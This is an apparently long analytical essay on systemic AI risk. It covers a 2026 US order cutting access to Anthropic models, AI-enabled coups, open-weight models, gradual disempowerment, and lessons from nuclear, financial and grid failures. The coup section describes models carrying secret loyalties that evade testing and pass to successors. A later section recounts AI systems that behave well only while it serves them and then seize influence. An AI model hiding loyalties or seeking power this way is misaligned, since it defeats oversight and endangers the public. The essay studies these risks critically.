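On 12 June 2026 the US government overruled Anthropic on who could use its models. It ordered the company to stop foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version with extra safeguards that Anthropic had released to the public three days earlier. The order covered foreigners inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic turned both models off for all customers to make sure it complied, although the government had not demanded a general shutdown, as CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* explains.

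Mike Masnick (2026), writing on the technology blog Techdirt, attributes the order to a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, and says Amazon had alerted the government. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls and warns that companies may now need ways to check their users' nationality.

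The US order cut off ENISA, while the security companies Dragos and Cisco kept their access to the earlier preview (Constantin, *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*, 2026). About two weeks later, the Commerce Secretary allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to trusted cyber defenders, but Fable 5 remained restricted (Constantin, *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders*, 2026). By then the order had also led to a lawsuit against the government (Hale, *'Way out of line'*, 2026).

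For customers this was an outage that no engineer could fix, and it lasted weeks, whereas the technical failures had lasted hours or days. The practical harm was probably modest, because few customers could have become dependent on Fable 5 in three days. A similar order against a model that hospitals had used for years would be far more serious.

An ordinary backup might not help against a government order to cut off access. A German company that keeps OpenAI as a backup for Anthropic has two suppliers, but both are under US jurisdiction. In *The Off-Switch Problem*, Schoemaker argues that people abroad can lose access overnight because of a government they had no part in choosing. Stanciuc (2026) argues in an opinion piece, *Who decides who gets to use a piece of software?*, that such an order sets a precedent that will remain even if the order is reversed.

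Earlier in 2026, Anthropic and the US Department of Defense quarrelled over how the military could use Anthropic's models. The department wanted to use them for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The department declared Anthropic a risk to its supply chain, and Anthropic challenged that decision in court.

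An elected government has a better claim than a company to decide what the law should allow. But a supplier that can refuse the government is a check on officials who might abuse their power, and that check disappears if the government can punish any company that refuses. In both disputes, the two sides limited each other to some extent. Most people who used the models, or whom the military might have used them to watch, had no part in either decision.

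### Taking power with less human help

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) presents an extreme form of the power argument, that AI could let a small group seize control of a country without needing many people to cooperate.

The argument that AI could enable coups starts from how people seize power now. In the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson discusses military coups, in which part of the armed forces takes over, and executive coups, in which a leader already in office removes the limits on that office. Both usually need soldiers to follow orders, officials to keep working, and other armed people to stand aside, and they fail if enough of these people refuse.

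AI could remove this obstacle if it became able to do the work of soldiers, officials and engineers. The paper describes three ways in which a few people might then gain control:

- AI workers could be openly loyal to one leader, so that orders no longer pass through people who might refuse.
- Someone could train AI systems with a secret loyalty, which they hide until it matters.
- A small group could keep for itself systems that are much better than everyone else's at planning, persuasion or hacking.

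Secret loyalties could be especially hard to remove. AI systems already help to build their successors, and Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration* (80,000 Hours) describes how a secretly loyal system might pass its loyalty on. An army could then buy a later model from a supplier it trusts, test it and fail to detect the loyalty.

Replacing people with copies of one AI model can make it much more likely that nobody resists an illegal order. Suppose the order needs 100 officers to carry it out, and each has a 5 per cent chance of refusing or warning someone. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody refuses or warns anyone is 0.95^100, or about 0.6 per cent. If 100 copies of one model replace the officers and all make the same decision, with the same 5 per cent chance of resisting, the chance that none resists is 95 per cent.

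Real officers influence one another, and in a frightened army they may all obey. But if developers train a model never to help with a coup, every copy will refuse, which would make the model a better safeguard than most armies have. A plotter would need to change the training or find a way around it. The risk of a coup therefore depends heavily on who can alter the model and whether anybody else would notice.

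Critics can object that nobody has replaced an army with AI. As long as soldiers, police and power-station workers are human, a usurper still needs many of them. 80,000 Hours accepts that the scenarios may sound far-fetched and that militaries will hopefully be cautious. But it argues that rivalry between great powers might rush them, and that a few battalions have sometimes seized a country when the rest of the army stayed out of it. This answers part of the objection, but those coups succeeded because other people chose not to resist. To enable a similar takeover, AI would have to make people less likely to resist or make their resistance ineffective.

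Another objection is that almost everyone would want to prevent such a seizure, including most people who are powerful now, since they would have a lot to lose. Their opposition helps if they can see the seizure coming, but it helps less if the seizure depends on secret loyalties or if each powerful group thinks it can win. Taking over one institution would also leave others in place, as 80,000 Hours acknowledges, because no single institution makes all the important decisions today.

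In the comments on *AI-enabled coups*, some readers debated whether a human coup would make an AI takeover less likely. If AI systems captured a country and then handed it to the person who had asked them to, that would at least suggest that they do what people tell them. One commenter replied that the plotters would have made a takeover easier, because they would have to trust the AI with seizing power and couldn't easily use other people to monitor it.

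Coups are a familiar danger, and there is a long record of power depending on other people's cooperation. The idea that AI could replace that cooperation is speculative, because nobody has observed it happening. Evidence could appear well before any coup, for example if armies began to buy systems that carry out orders without a person who could refuse, or if auditors found a hidden loyalty in a model.

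### Open models and changing leaders

One reply to both arguments is that anyone can download a nearly equivalent model. Neither Anthropic nor a foreign government can switch off a copy that a bank already holds. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that on 3 December the best downloadable model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best closed models that the public could use. The best downloadable American model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

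This is a strong reply to the outage argument, but it has two practical limits. The bank still needs chips or rented computers to run a large model, and a few companies dominate the supply of both. It also has to maintain the model itself. If it installs a model beforehand and practises using it, it has a real backup, even if the answers are slightly worse, about as good as those of the best closed models three months ago.

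Pointing to the gap between public models is a weaker reply to the argument about power, because that gap understates the leader's advantage. A company can use its best model internally before anyone else has it, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. The gap also varies by task. In cybersecurity it was six to seven months in October, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026).

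A three-month lead matters more when progress is faster. If the best models double their ability on some task every six months, they are 1.4 times as good as models three months behind. If AI research speeds up until they double every month, they are eight times as good. Downloadable models also exist only because a few companies choose to publish them. In November 2026 the Chinese company Alibaba released its new flagship model without making it downloadable, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026).

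Another reply is that no company stays in front for long, so one that mistreats its customers can lose them. Menlo estimated that OpenAI had 50 per cent of business spending on language models in 2023, Anthropic 12 per cent and Google 7 per cent. Two years later, OpenAI's share had almost halved and Anthropic led the market.

However, the market became no less concentrated. The squares of those three companies' shares added up to 2,693 in 2023 and 2,770 in 2025. The leader changed, but customers depended on the leading companies about as much as before. Competition gives a supplier a good reason to treat paying customers well, but it does less for people who never chose the supplier, such as job applicants whom an employer's model rejects.

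### Why spreading control is difficult

Having more developers and sharing powerful models more widely could reduce the dangers of concentrated control, but it could also make other risks worse. 80,000 Hours points out that a sole developer would face no competitive pressure to neglect safety, and that fewer people could misuse AI to make biological weapons if only one organisation had AI capable of helping. A government can also inspect three laboratories more thoroughly than thirty.

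Suppose that each developer of a powerful model has a 5 per cent chance of being reckless or malicious, independently of the others:

| Number of equally capable developers | Chance that at least one is dangerous | Chance that all of them are |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 14% | about 0.01% |
| 20 | 64% | practically zero |

The middle column matters when one developer can cause the disaster alone, for instance by letting somebody design a pathogen, so more developers mean more danger. The right-hand column matters when good developers can stop a bad one, and even a second or third developer then makes a large difference. For example, good developers might be able to stop a bad one from seizing power if their systems were as strong as its own.

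In cybersecurity, defenders can use a powerful model to repair flaws, but a single attacker may get in before they finish. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre linked part of the rise in attacks in autumn 2026 to cheap downloadable models. Such models also give foreign users some protection from an American shutdown, but nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. Moonshot tried to reduce the danger by leaving material on cyberattacks out of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5 to 81 per cent, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), so most of the ability remained.

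Concentration may not reduce rivalry either. A world with one developer might have no race, but 80,000 Hours warns that the struggle to become that developer could lead powerful people to take greater risks. Three companies that each believe the winner will control everything have more reason to cut corners than thirty that expect to share a market. Limiting the number of developers would also make more products depend on each model, as Narayanan and Kapoor warned.

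Some measures avoid much of this conflict. Checking models for secret loyalties makes it harder for people to seize power through AI, and may also catch an AI with dangerous aims of its own. 80,000 Hours suggests sharing the best capabilities widely when that is safe, and otherwise giving them to several trusted bodies, such as legislators and auditors. Project Glasswing came close to this by giving a dangerous model to many defenders without releasing it to everyone, though one company chose the recipients.

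Supervision can also move power instead of limiting it. If officials gain the right to inspect every laboratory and switch off any model, abusing AI will become harder for company leaders but easier for those officials. Dividing these rights among courts, legislators and outside assessors, some of whom already work inside laboratories, would make abuse harder for everyone. It would also slow decisions, which is a real drawback when attackers may be weeks away from having the same model.

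## Whether systemic failures could add up to catastrophe

No society has yet suffered an AI failure it could not recover from. Most of the systems hit by the CrowdStrike outage were running again within a week, and the fall in AI shares in November 2026 did not cause any bank to fail. Anyone who thinks systemic failures threaten humanity has to explain how events like these could add up to something much worse.

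How much worse things would have to get depends on what counts as a catastrophe. *The AI Risk Spectrum* calls a risk catastrophic if it affects about a tenth of the world's population, now more than 800 million people, but allows for eventual recovery. A risk is existential if humanity could never recover its full potential, because everyone had died or something had permanently ruled out a better future. The Black Death killed a third of Europe and the 1918 flu killed 50 to 100 million people, but neither was existential. The three accounts below are all meant to show an existential risk. An argument that doesn't show this could still give good reason to expect terrible disasters.

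### Small disruptions and a final shock

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Decisive risk is the risk of one sudden, overwhelming event. The standard example is a superintelligent machine that is given the goal of making as many paperclips as possible and turns the world's resources, including people, into paperclips. Accumulative risk comes from many smaller disruptions that wear down society's resilience until a modest shock causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, where emissions that each do little harm add up to a great deal of it.

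Her illustration takes place in 2040, when AI assistants and connected devices run much of daily life. Five kinds of harm have been building up:

- Manipulation: personalised propaganda and faked evidence have made sensible public debate nearly impossible.
- Insecurity: criminals use hacked household devices to attack power grids, and small laboratories use AI to design deadlier pathogens.
- Surveillance: democracies as well as dictatorships watch their citizens, who trust them less and censor themselves.
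- Economic trouble: AI has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 per cent control over 70 per cent of the world's wealth.
- Loss of rights: AI systems profile people unfairly, and often nobody is accountable.

Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts bring down financial markets that AI had already made unstable, and people riot. Years of disinformation make it harder to restore order. AI systems in hospitals and communications networks start to fail as conditions change. Governments are too busy with their own crises to coordinate a response, regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may never recover.

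The trigger in this story doesn't fit the hypothesis very well. Blacking out three continents at once is not a modest shock and would be a disaster even for a healthy society. A better illustration would be a blackout in one city that had the same result because everything else was already so fragile.

Small disruptions also don't pile up automatically, because people repair the damage. Suppose that a society collapses if its damage reaches 100, that AI failures add 8 each year, and that people then repair a fixed share of whatever damage there is. Over time the damage settles at a level where repairs keep pace with new failures:

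Damage left after repairs = 8 × (1 − share repaired) / share repaired

| Share repaired each year | Damage left after repairs | Damage just before repairs | Damage if an extra shock adds 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 | 16 | 46 |
| 10% | 72 | 80 | 110 |

The same extra shock destroys the society that repairs slowly but not the other. More frequent failures could have the same effect as slower repairs. If failures added 40 a year instead of 8, damage would reach 80 just before repairs even in the society that repairs half of it. The accumulative hypothesis therefore holds only if AI increases disruption faster than it improves people's ability to recover. A rising number of AI incidents is not enough to show this.

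Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity or preventing recovery. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and gives the example of Covid-19, which began in one region and soon disrupted economies everywhere.

Covid supports only part of this reply. It showed how fast trouble can spread, but most economies were growing again within a year or two. Interconnection would make a global collapse harder to recover from, though not impossible, because less help would come from places that escaped the disaster. *The AI Risk Spectrum* cites an analysis in which Rodriguez argues that a collapse with no later recovery is possible but extremely unlikely.

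### Several harms at once

A society may find repairs harder if AI causes several kinds of harm together. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, explores this possibility. A polycrisis is a set of crises that make one another worse, and the model has three claims:

1. HARMS: AI will cause several distinct kinds of harm.
2. INTERACTION: these harms will interact, making the total much greater than the sum of what each would have caused alone.
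3. CATASTROPHE: the total will be large enough to cause, or amount to, an existential catastrophe.

Bales starts from a world without the usual ingredients of a takeover story. He assumes that:

- many governments, companies and other human institutions continue to share power
- change is fast, but slow enough for people to keep up with the help of AI tools
- AI agents become common, but none has insatiable goals like the paperclip machine's

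He also assumes that AI becomes much more capable and plays a central part in the economy, and he doesn't argue for any of these assumptions.

Bales defends the model as plausible, not probable. He compares his approach to NASA's studies of how a space mission could go wrong, where a failure only has to be plausible to be worth investigating. This is a sensible reason to study polycrisis, but a conclusion that depends on three plausible claims can still be unlikely.

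HARMS has the best support, and that support has grown since Bales finished the paper in February 2025. He described the hacking skills of language models as rudimentary, which was no longer true by the time of Claude Mythos Preview. Other harms on his list are less certain. He acknowledges that disinformation campaigns have plausibly had little effect on election results so far, and that new kinds of work might replace the jobs AI takes. The documented harms are also far from existential. Bales's example of a costly cyberattack is WannaCry, which cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million.

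INTERACTION is a claim about amounts:

Harm from A and B together > harm from A alone + harm from B alone

Suppose a cyberattack alone would close a hospital for a week and do 10 units of harm, and false rumours alone would do 5. If the rumours make people ignore official instructions, so that the hospital stays closed for three weeks, the total harm is 35 units instead of 15.

Bales focuses on harms that reduce a society's ability to deal with other harms, and gives four ways this could happen. Unemployment and inequality can lead to unrest. Repeated emergencies can use up money and staff, as Covid did in British hospitals. Rich people can buy protection from many harms, which gives them less reason to act. Disinformation can stop people from agreeing on what the problem is.

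All four have precedents without AI, which makes INTERACTION believable. But interactions can reduce harm too. The Medicare breach, for example, gave Australia more reason to pass an AI safety law, which might prevent unrelated harms. Bales notes that a dramatic accident might lead to careful regulation, and that AI could make governments more capable. He sets both effects aside because he wants to know how things could go badly wrong. That is a reasonable way to look for dangers, but INTERACTION depends on the balance of good and bad effects, so the bad ones alone can't establish it.

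CATASTROPHE has the weakest support, and Bales himself calls any argument for it speculative. He describes three routes:

- A few people, companies or countries gain extreme power and keep it.
- AI systems gradually take over most important decisions, and people can't take them back.
- A weakened society fails to stop AI systems that seize power.

Bales drops his earlier assumptions for these routes because those assumptions describe only how the world starts. This is consistent, but it makes the model less of an alternative to the takeover story than it first appears. He says polycrisis strengthens the existing arguments for a takeover but doesn't provide an independent one. The route through extreme power has the same main difficulties as the argument about coups. The most distinctive route is the gradual loss of control over decisions, which other researchers have worked out in more detail.

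### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control without a crash, a coup or a hostile machine. It argues that institutions serve people partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions need people's labour and cooperation. If AI can do the work, this need may fade, and votes and strikes may lose some of their force.

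In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. A company sells coffee because its customers can pay for it, and most of them can pay because somebody needs their work. If AI did their work and nothing replaced their wages, companies would have less reason to care what they wanted.

Governments also need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and so depend less on their citizens. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies could also depend less on its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues make a similar argument about culture. A movement that ruins its followers usually dies out with them, but AI systems could keep spreading its ideas.

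Kulveit and colleagues think that using one institution to correct another can just move the problem from one to the other. For example, if a government supports people who have lost their jobs to AI, those people come to depend on the government just as it depends less on them. Competition makes this worse, because companies and countries that keep people in charge may lose to those that don't.

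They distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Suppose an economy produces 100 and workers receive 60. If AI raises output to 1,000 and workers receive 100, they are two-thirds richer, but their share has fallen from 60 to 10 per cent. This relative disempowerment could easily go unnoticed because workers are better off than before. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to afford necessities, perhaps because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

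The history behind this argument is real, but it doesn't settle what would happen. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one while earning a great deal from it, which suggests that good institutions can outlast the needs that helped to create them. But even oil states need human soldiers and officials. AI could remove much more of that need than oil has, so neither optimism nor pessimism has a close precedent.

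Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described a similar future in *What failure looks like* (2019). He expected AI to be better at achieving goals that people can measure than at achieving what they want. For example, AI might help a police force suppress complaints, which would reduce reported crime but not crime itself. People would correct such problems for a while, but eventually the systems would become too complicated for them to understand. There might be no clear moment when everyone agreed that something had gone wrong.

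The second half of Christiano's article is closer to a takeover story. In it, some AI systems learn to seek influence and behave well as long as doing so helps them. Then a war, natural disaster or cyberattack sets off a cascade of automation failures, and people can't regain control. This scenario combines a systemic failure with AI that has aims of its own. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, AI doesn't need such aims, because it is enough for people and institutions to follow ordinary incentives.

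### Whether people would notice and resist

These accounts may underestimate how much people would resist. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. include feedback that increases the danger but leave out feedback that limits it. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on AI. Countries will also adopt AI at different speeds and under different laws, which makes a uniform worldwide decline less likely.

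The criticism is only partly fair. Kasirzadeh's scenario does include protests and riots, although they only deepen the crisis. Kulveit and colleagues also consider resistance, but they expect competition to weaken it and AI-assisted policing to make protest less effective. The loom-breakers failed to stop the looms. Jedlička doesn't promise that resistance would end well, and thinks it could turn violent. He also warns against taking too much comfort from past recoveries, because societies might not be as lucky with an AI more intelligent than people.

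People can only resist a loss they notice. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that cultural disempowerment makes itself hard to notice, because people judge their culture by preferences they got from it. If AI changed those preferences slowly, people might feel they had just come to want different things. This is possible but hard to test, because people could be content whether the change was healthy or harmful. Researchers could make some progress by recording what people want before they start to rely on AI, and later asking whether they approve of how they have changed.

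People can rely on AI without losing control to it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, argues that deferring to an AI's advice is not harmful in itself. The harm depends on whether the advice distorts people's view of reality or leads them to make judgements that don't reflect their own values. A count of how often people follow AI advice would therefore exaggerate the problem. Even a good measure of harm to individual users couldn't show whether the larger claim about institutions is true.

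Tom Davidson, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, is more optimistic about handing decisions to AI. In *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, he argues that AI that does what people intend could make better decisions than they do and give them more effective control over events, so refusing to hand over decisions could be a serious mistake. He also thinks people would have time to understand a gradual danger and respond to it with AI's help, whereas a coup or takeover might be unstoppable by the time it was obvious.

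Kulveit and colleagues answer part of this by pointing out that each AI system can do what its user asks while society moves away from what people want. If every company's AI lobbies skilfully for that company, each company gets what it paid for, but the public may still end up with worse laws.

AI seems most likely to help institutions coordinate when they share a goal and lack information or time, and it may help less when they are rivals. Clearer booking instructions helped the competing agents in Paliskara and colleagues' clinic experiment, but rival companies and countries would first have to agree on such rules.

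### From dependence to permanent loss

Critics can reasonably complain that all these accounts become vague near the end. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) partly answers this complaint with a flowchart for a gradual loss of control. In it, AI is used more widely as it becomes more capable, this displaces people from paid work, and people without work can't afford what they need to survive. The flowchart at least shows where someone could intervene. For example, a government could prevent the last step by taxing AI companies and sharing out the money, even if it did nothing about the earlier steps. The flowchart doesn't show how likely each step is.

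Kasirzadeh replies to a similar complaint, that the accumulative model is too complex to be useful. She thinks the complexity is realistic and that researchers should address it with simulations and better monitoring. But she acknowledges nobody yet knows which early signs would show that a society is close to its limit. Without such signs, a quiet year could mean either that society is coping well or that it is becoming more fragile.

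Permanence is the hardest thing to establish. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* says that people are permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way of getting it back. Dependence alone meets neither condition. Airline passengers depend completely on the pilot in flight, but governments can still change the safety rules and airlines can replace the crew. To meet the second condition, AI would have to remove every realistic way of reversing a decision, including new laws, strikes and revolts.

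Part of the disagreement is also about values. Bales would count it as an existential catastrophe if people lived reasonably well under AI control but permanently missed a much better future. Some readers wouldn't, and convincing them would require additional steps to show that systemic failures could lead to mass death or lasting misery.

### What evidence could show

The early stages of each account are open to observation:

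| Account | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Accumulative risk | As institutions rely more on AI, they take longer to recover from similar shocks | Recovery times stay the same or get shorter |
| Polycrisis | Places with several AI harms suffer much more than the separate harms would predict | The harms only add up, or one leads to reforms that reduce the others |
| Gradual disempowerment | Institutions that need fewer people also respond less to what people want | Institutions automate heavily and remain just as responsive |

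Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of the economy, the share of major company decisions that AI mostly makes, and the share of popular culture that it creates. These figures would be useful, but they measure how much people use AI more than how much control they have lost. A company might let AI make 90 per cent of its decisions and still be able to overrule any of them. Tracking how often people try to reverse an AI's decision, and how often they succeed, would reveal more.

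Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model in which wages rise early in automation, then collapse before AI can do every task. A few years of rising wages would therefore count against a prediction of immediate mass poverty, but would not refute their account.

No one could confirm that a loss was permanent until it was too late to prevent it. But if Jedlička is right that countries will adopt AI at different speeds, some will face these problems years before others. If a country automated much of its government and later took important decisions back, that would be good evidence that such losses are reversible. If its people tried and failed, other countries might still have time to act on the warning.

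## How systemic risks were recognised in finance, nuclear power and other fields

Nobody can yet check whether the worst warnings about AI will come true. People have given similar warnings about reactors, banks, power grids and older computers, and enough time has passed to tell whether most of those were right.

### Nuclear power and the beta factor

A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after the reactor shuts down, so plants keep backup diesel generators to power the cooling pumps. If a plant has two generators that each fail to start once in 1,000 attempts, and the failures are independent, both will fail together only once in a million attempts.

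Backups may not fail independently. In a common-cause failure, one shared cause makes several backups or components fail, such as contaminated fuel or a mistake that a mechanic repeats on two generators. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies* distinguishes this from a cascade, in which one component's failure causes another to fail.

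Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, credit K. N. Fleming with a simple way to allow for shared causes, which he introduced in 1975. The beta factor, β, is the share of a component's failures that have a shared cause. If p is the chance that one generator fails, then:

P(both fail) = βp + [(1 − β)p]²

The first term is the probability that both generators fail from a shared cause, and the second is the probability that both fail by coincidence. If a tenth of failures have a shared cause, the first term is 0.0001 and the second is less than 0.000001. The two generators therefore fail together about once in 10,000 demands, a hundred times as often as in the first calculation.

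A third generator would hardly help, although it would cut the risk a thousandfold if failures were independent. The first term stays the same however many generators the plant buys, partly because the formula assumes that a shared cause disables all of them. That assumption can exaggerate the danger in a large group. The plant would do better to make each generator more reliable, or to make them less alike by using different rooms, designs and maintenance crews.

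Estimating β is the hard part. Rausand and Lundteigen describe a 1987 checklist that scores a system on factors such as separation, similarity and training. It gives β values from 0.3 for the worst systems to 0.001 for the best. With those values, the two generators would fail together from once in about 3,300 demands to once in about 500,000.

### From Browns Ferry to Fukushima

The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which Norman Rasmussen led for the US government, gave the first official guidance on common-cause failure. Its method was cruder than Fleming's. When the analysts didn't know how far backups depended on each other, they could take a middle value between complete dependence and independence. By that method, the two generators would both fail about once in 32,000 demands. The study estimated that a reactor core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation.

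A fire demonstrated the problem while Rasmussen's team was still revising its draft. In March 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama who was using a candle to look for air leaks around some cables ignited the foam sealing the gap. The fire damaged about 1,600 cables. Cables for different safety systems ran close together, so one reactor lost all its emergency core cooling systems, and its operators had to use a pump meant for another purpose to keep the core covered with water.

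In 1978 a review panel approved of the study's general method but found that the study greatly understated the uncertainty in its figures. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its support for the study's summary in January 1979.

Two months later, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Somebody had left two valves closed, so none of the backup pumps could send water to the steam generators. This was a common-cause failure, but operators found it after eight minutes, and investigators thought it contributed little to the damage. A relief valve had also stuck open, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling. The accident made the study look better, because the study had given small leaks and human error more weight than many designers had.

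In 1977, operators at an Ohio nuclear plant made a mistake similar to the one later made at Three Mile Island, but it caused no serious harm. Bert Dunn, an engineer at the company that designed both reactors, recognised the danger and wrote a memo in February 1978 urging the company to warn its customers. The warning never reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

The IAEA's *Procedures for conducting common cause failure analysis in probabilistic safety assessment* (1992) reported that most of the recent risk studies had found that common-cause failures contributed significantly to core damage. The agency generally treated backups of completely different design as safe from such failures, although Knight and Leveson's experiment had already cast doubt on this for software.

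On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the outside power supply to the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan, and a tsunami then flooded generators and electrical equipment, much of it in basements. Only one of the plant's 13 backup generators kept supplying power, and three reactor cores melted. An article in Nuclear Engineering International attributes the accident to an over-simple rule that a safety system must still work if any one component fails. Engineers had long known the rule's limits but had not dealt with them systematically.

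The plant's owner, TEPCO, also had a more specific warning. In 2008 its engineers calculated that a tsunami there could reach 15.7 metres, slightly higher than the one that came. Managers considered the calculation too hypothetical to act on and asked for more research. TEPCO gave the figure to the regulator four days before the disaster. It was well known that water could ruin a generator, but the possibility of a wave that high at the site was still an inference.

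Safety studies had also mostly examined one reactor at a time, so they were of little use for estimating the chance that three would melt down in the same week.

### The warnings before the 2008 financial crisis

Bank supervisors missed a similar risk. Suppose that ten banks each lend only in their own town. Each town has a one in ten chance of a slump in any year, independently of the others. A slump costs the local bank 20, and a bank fails if it loses more than 5. The banks then swap loans until each holds a tenth of every town's loans. Now a slump costs each bank 2, so all ten survive a year with one or two slumps, but all ten fail in a year with three or more.

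| | Each bank lends in one town | Banks share all the loans |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a particular bank fails in a year | 10% | 7% |
| Chance that all ten fail in the same year | 1 in 10 billion | 7% |

A supervisor checking any one bank would correctly conclude that it had become safer. Before 2008, banks bundled mortgages and sold them to investors around the world, which spread the risk in much the same way. The danger was greater than in the example because house prices fell across the United States at once.

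*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* traces the place of systemic risk in financial policy to a 1990 report by a committee led by the central banker Alexandre Lamfalussy. The report influenced European rules meant to stop one bank's failure from disrupting payments to others. Those rules covered losses that spread from bank to bank, but not exposures that banks had in common.

In August 2005, Raghuram Rajan, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, warned central bankers at their annual meeting in Jackson Hole, Wyoming, about investment managers behaving alike. In *Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?*, Rajan (2005) explained that managers are paid to beat their competitors. One way to look successful is to take "tail risks", which pay well in most years but occasionally cause enormous losses. Managers are also safer doing what everyone else does,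 because nobody looks especially bad when they all lose.

Rajan thought these habits reinforced each other in a boom. Banks could sell their simplest risks, but they kept some of the most complicated ones and depended on being able to trade quickly in a crisis. He concluded that finance had made most people better off but might also have increased the chance, though still small, of "a catastrophic meltdown".

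In the Minneapolis Fed's *Interview with Raghuram Rajan* (2009), Rajan recalled that measures of how close banks were to default hadn't shown them getting safer, despite the talk of spreading risk. But he couldn't tell whether the banks were taking too much risk.

Many of Rajan's listeners thought he was wrong. The meeting was a tribute to Alan Greenspan, the departing chairman of the Federal Reserve. Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury Secretary, called the paper's premise misguided. According to a book review published by LSE, Rajan later compared himself to "an early Christian who had wandered into a convention of half-starved lions".

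Donald Kohn, a Federal Reserve governor, replied in *Comments on Raghuram G. Rajan's Paper* (2005) that banks had kept lending between 2001 and 2003 even as share prices plunged and defaults rose. He added that output and inflation had become steadier over the previous 20 years, and that the rich country with the worst financial trouble was Japan, which still relied on traditional banks. But he accepted that investors might be complacent.

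This was real evidence, but it came from shocks that had not badly damaged the banks. As Rajan said in 2009, cutting interest rates had worked because banks could still lend. The ten firms that shared their debts evenly would have had the same reassuring record until a loss exceeded their limit.

Others had also warned about parts of the problem. A housing charity in California began alerting Greenspan to predatory lending in 1999, according to America (2011). The official US inquiry, the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, concluded that the crisis was avoidable and that financial leaders had ignored warnings. In *Dissenting Statement*, three of its members, Hennessey, Holtz-Eakin and Thomas, objected that Europe had a credit bubble too, so the failings of American regulators couldn't be the whole explanation.

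Even Rajan, who had thought a crisis was possible, never expected one so severe. Most of his critics changed their minds only when it came.

### The blackout of 2003

Experts on power grids already accepted that a local fault could spread. A 1965 blackout had cut off about 30 million people in the northeastern United States and Canada. When power lines fail, their electricity flows through other lines, which may then overload and fail too.

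This happened again on 14 August 2003. At 14:14 a software fault began to disable the alarms in the control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, without the operators realising. Between 15:05 and 15:42, three of its main power lines sagged into overgrown trees and shut off. Smaller lines then began to fail. At 16:05:57 another main line shut off, and the failures soon spread across several states and into Ontario.

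By 16:12 the region's grid had broken into separate islands, many without power. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) estimates that about 50 million people lived in the affected area. Some parts of the United States had no power for four days, and the blackout cost the country between $4 billion and $10 billion.

In the North American blackout of August 2003, grid operators had nearly two hours to contain the problem after their alarms began to fail, but only about six minutes once the last main line had gone. The grid had become much more tightly coupled during the afternoon, meaning that a failure in one part spread to others more quickly. Investigators found that cutting off 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron in time could have prevented the wider collapse, which cut off 61,800 megawatts. Much of the equipment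 also shut itself down to avoid damage, as designed, which left the rest of the grid worse off.

*August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), a report by NERC, the North American grid reliability council, attributes the blackout to decisions by people and organisations, including the failure to trim trees near power lines. The industry had reliability rules, but following them was voluntary. Engineers already believed that failures could cascade through the grid, but the blackout changed minds about whether to enforce the rules.

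### A theory about the ozone layer

The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland had no earlier disaster to cite when they published a theory about the ozone layer in 1974. Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs much of the Sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Spray cans and refrigerators used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were popular partly because they hardly react with anything. Molina and Rowland realised that this allowed CFCs to drift high into the atmosphere, where ultraviolet light would break them apart and release chlorine. The chlorine would then destroy ozone in two steps:

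Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom is free again after the second step, so a single atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules. Each spray can does almost no harm, but the gases from millions of them build up for decades.

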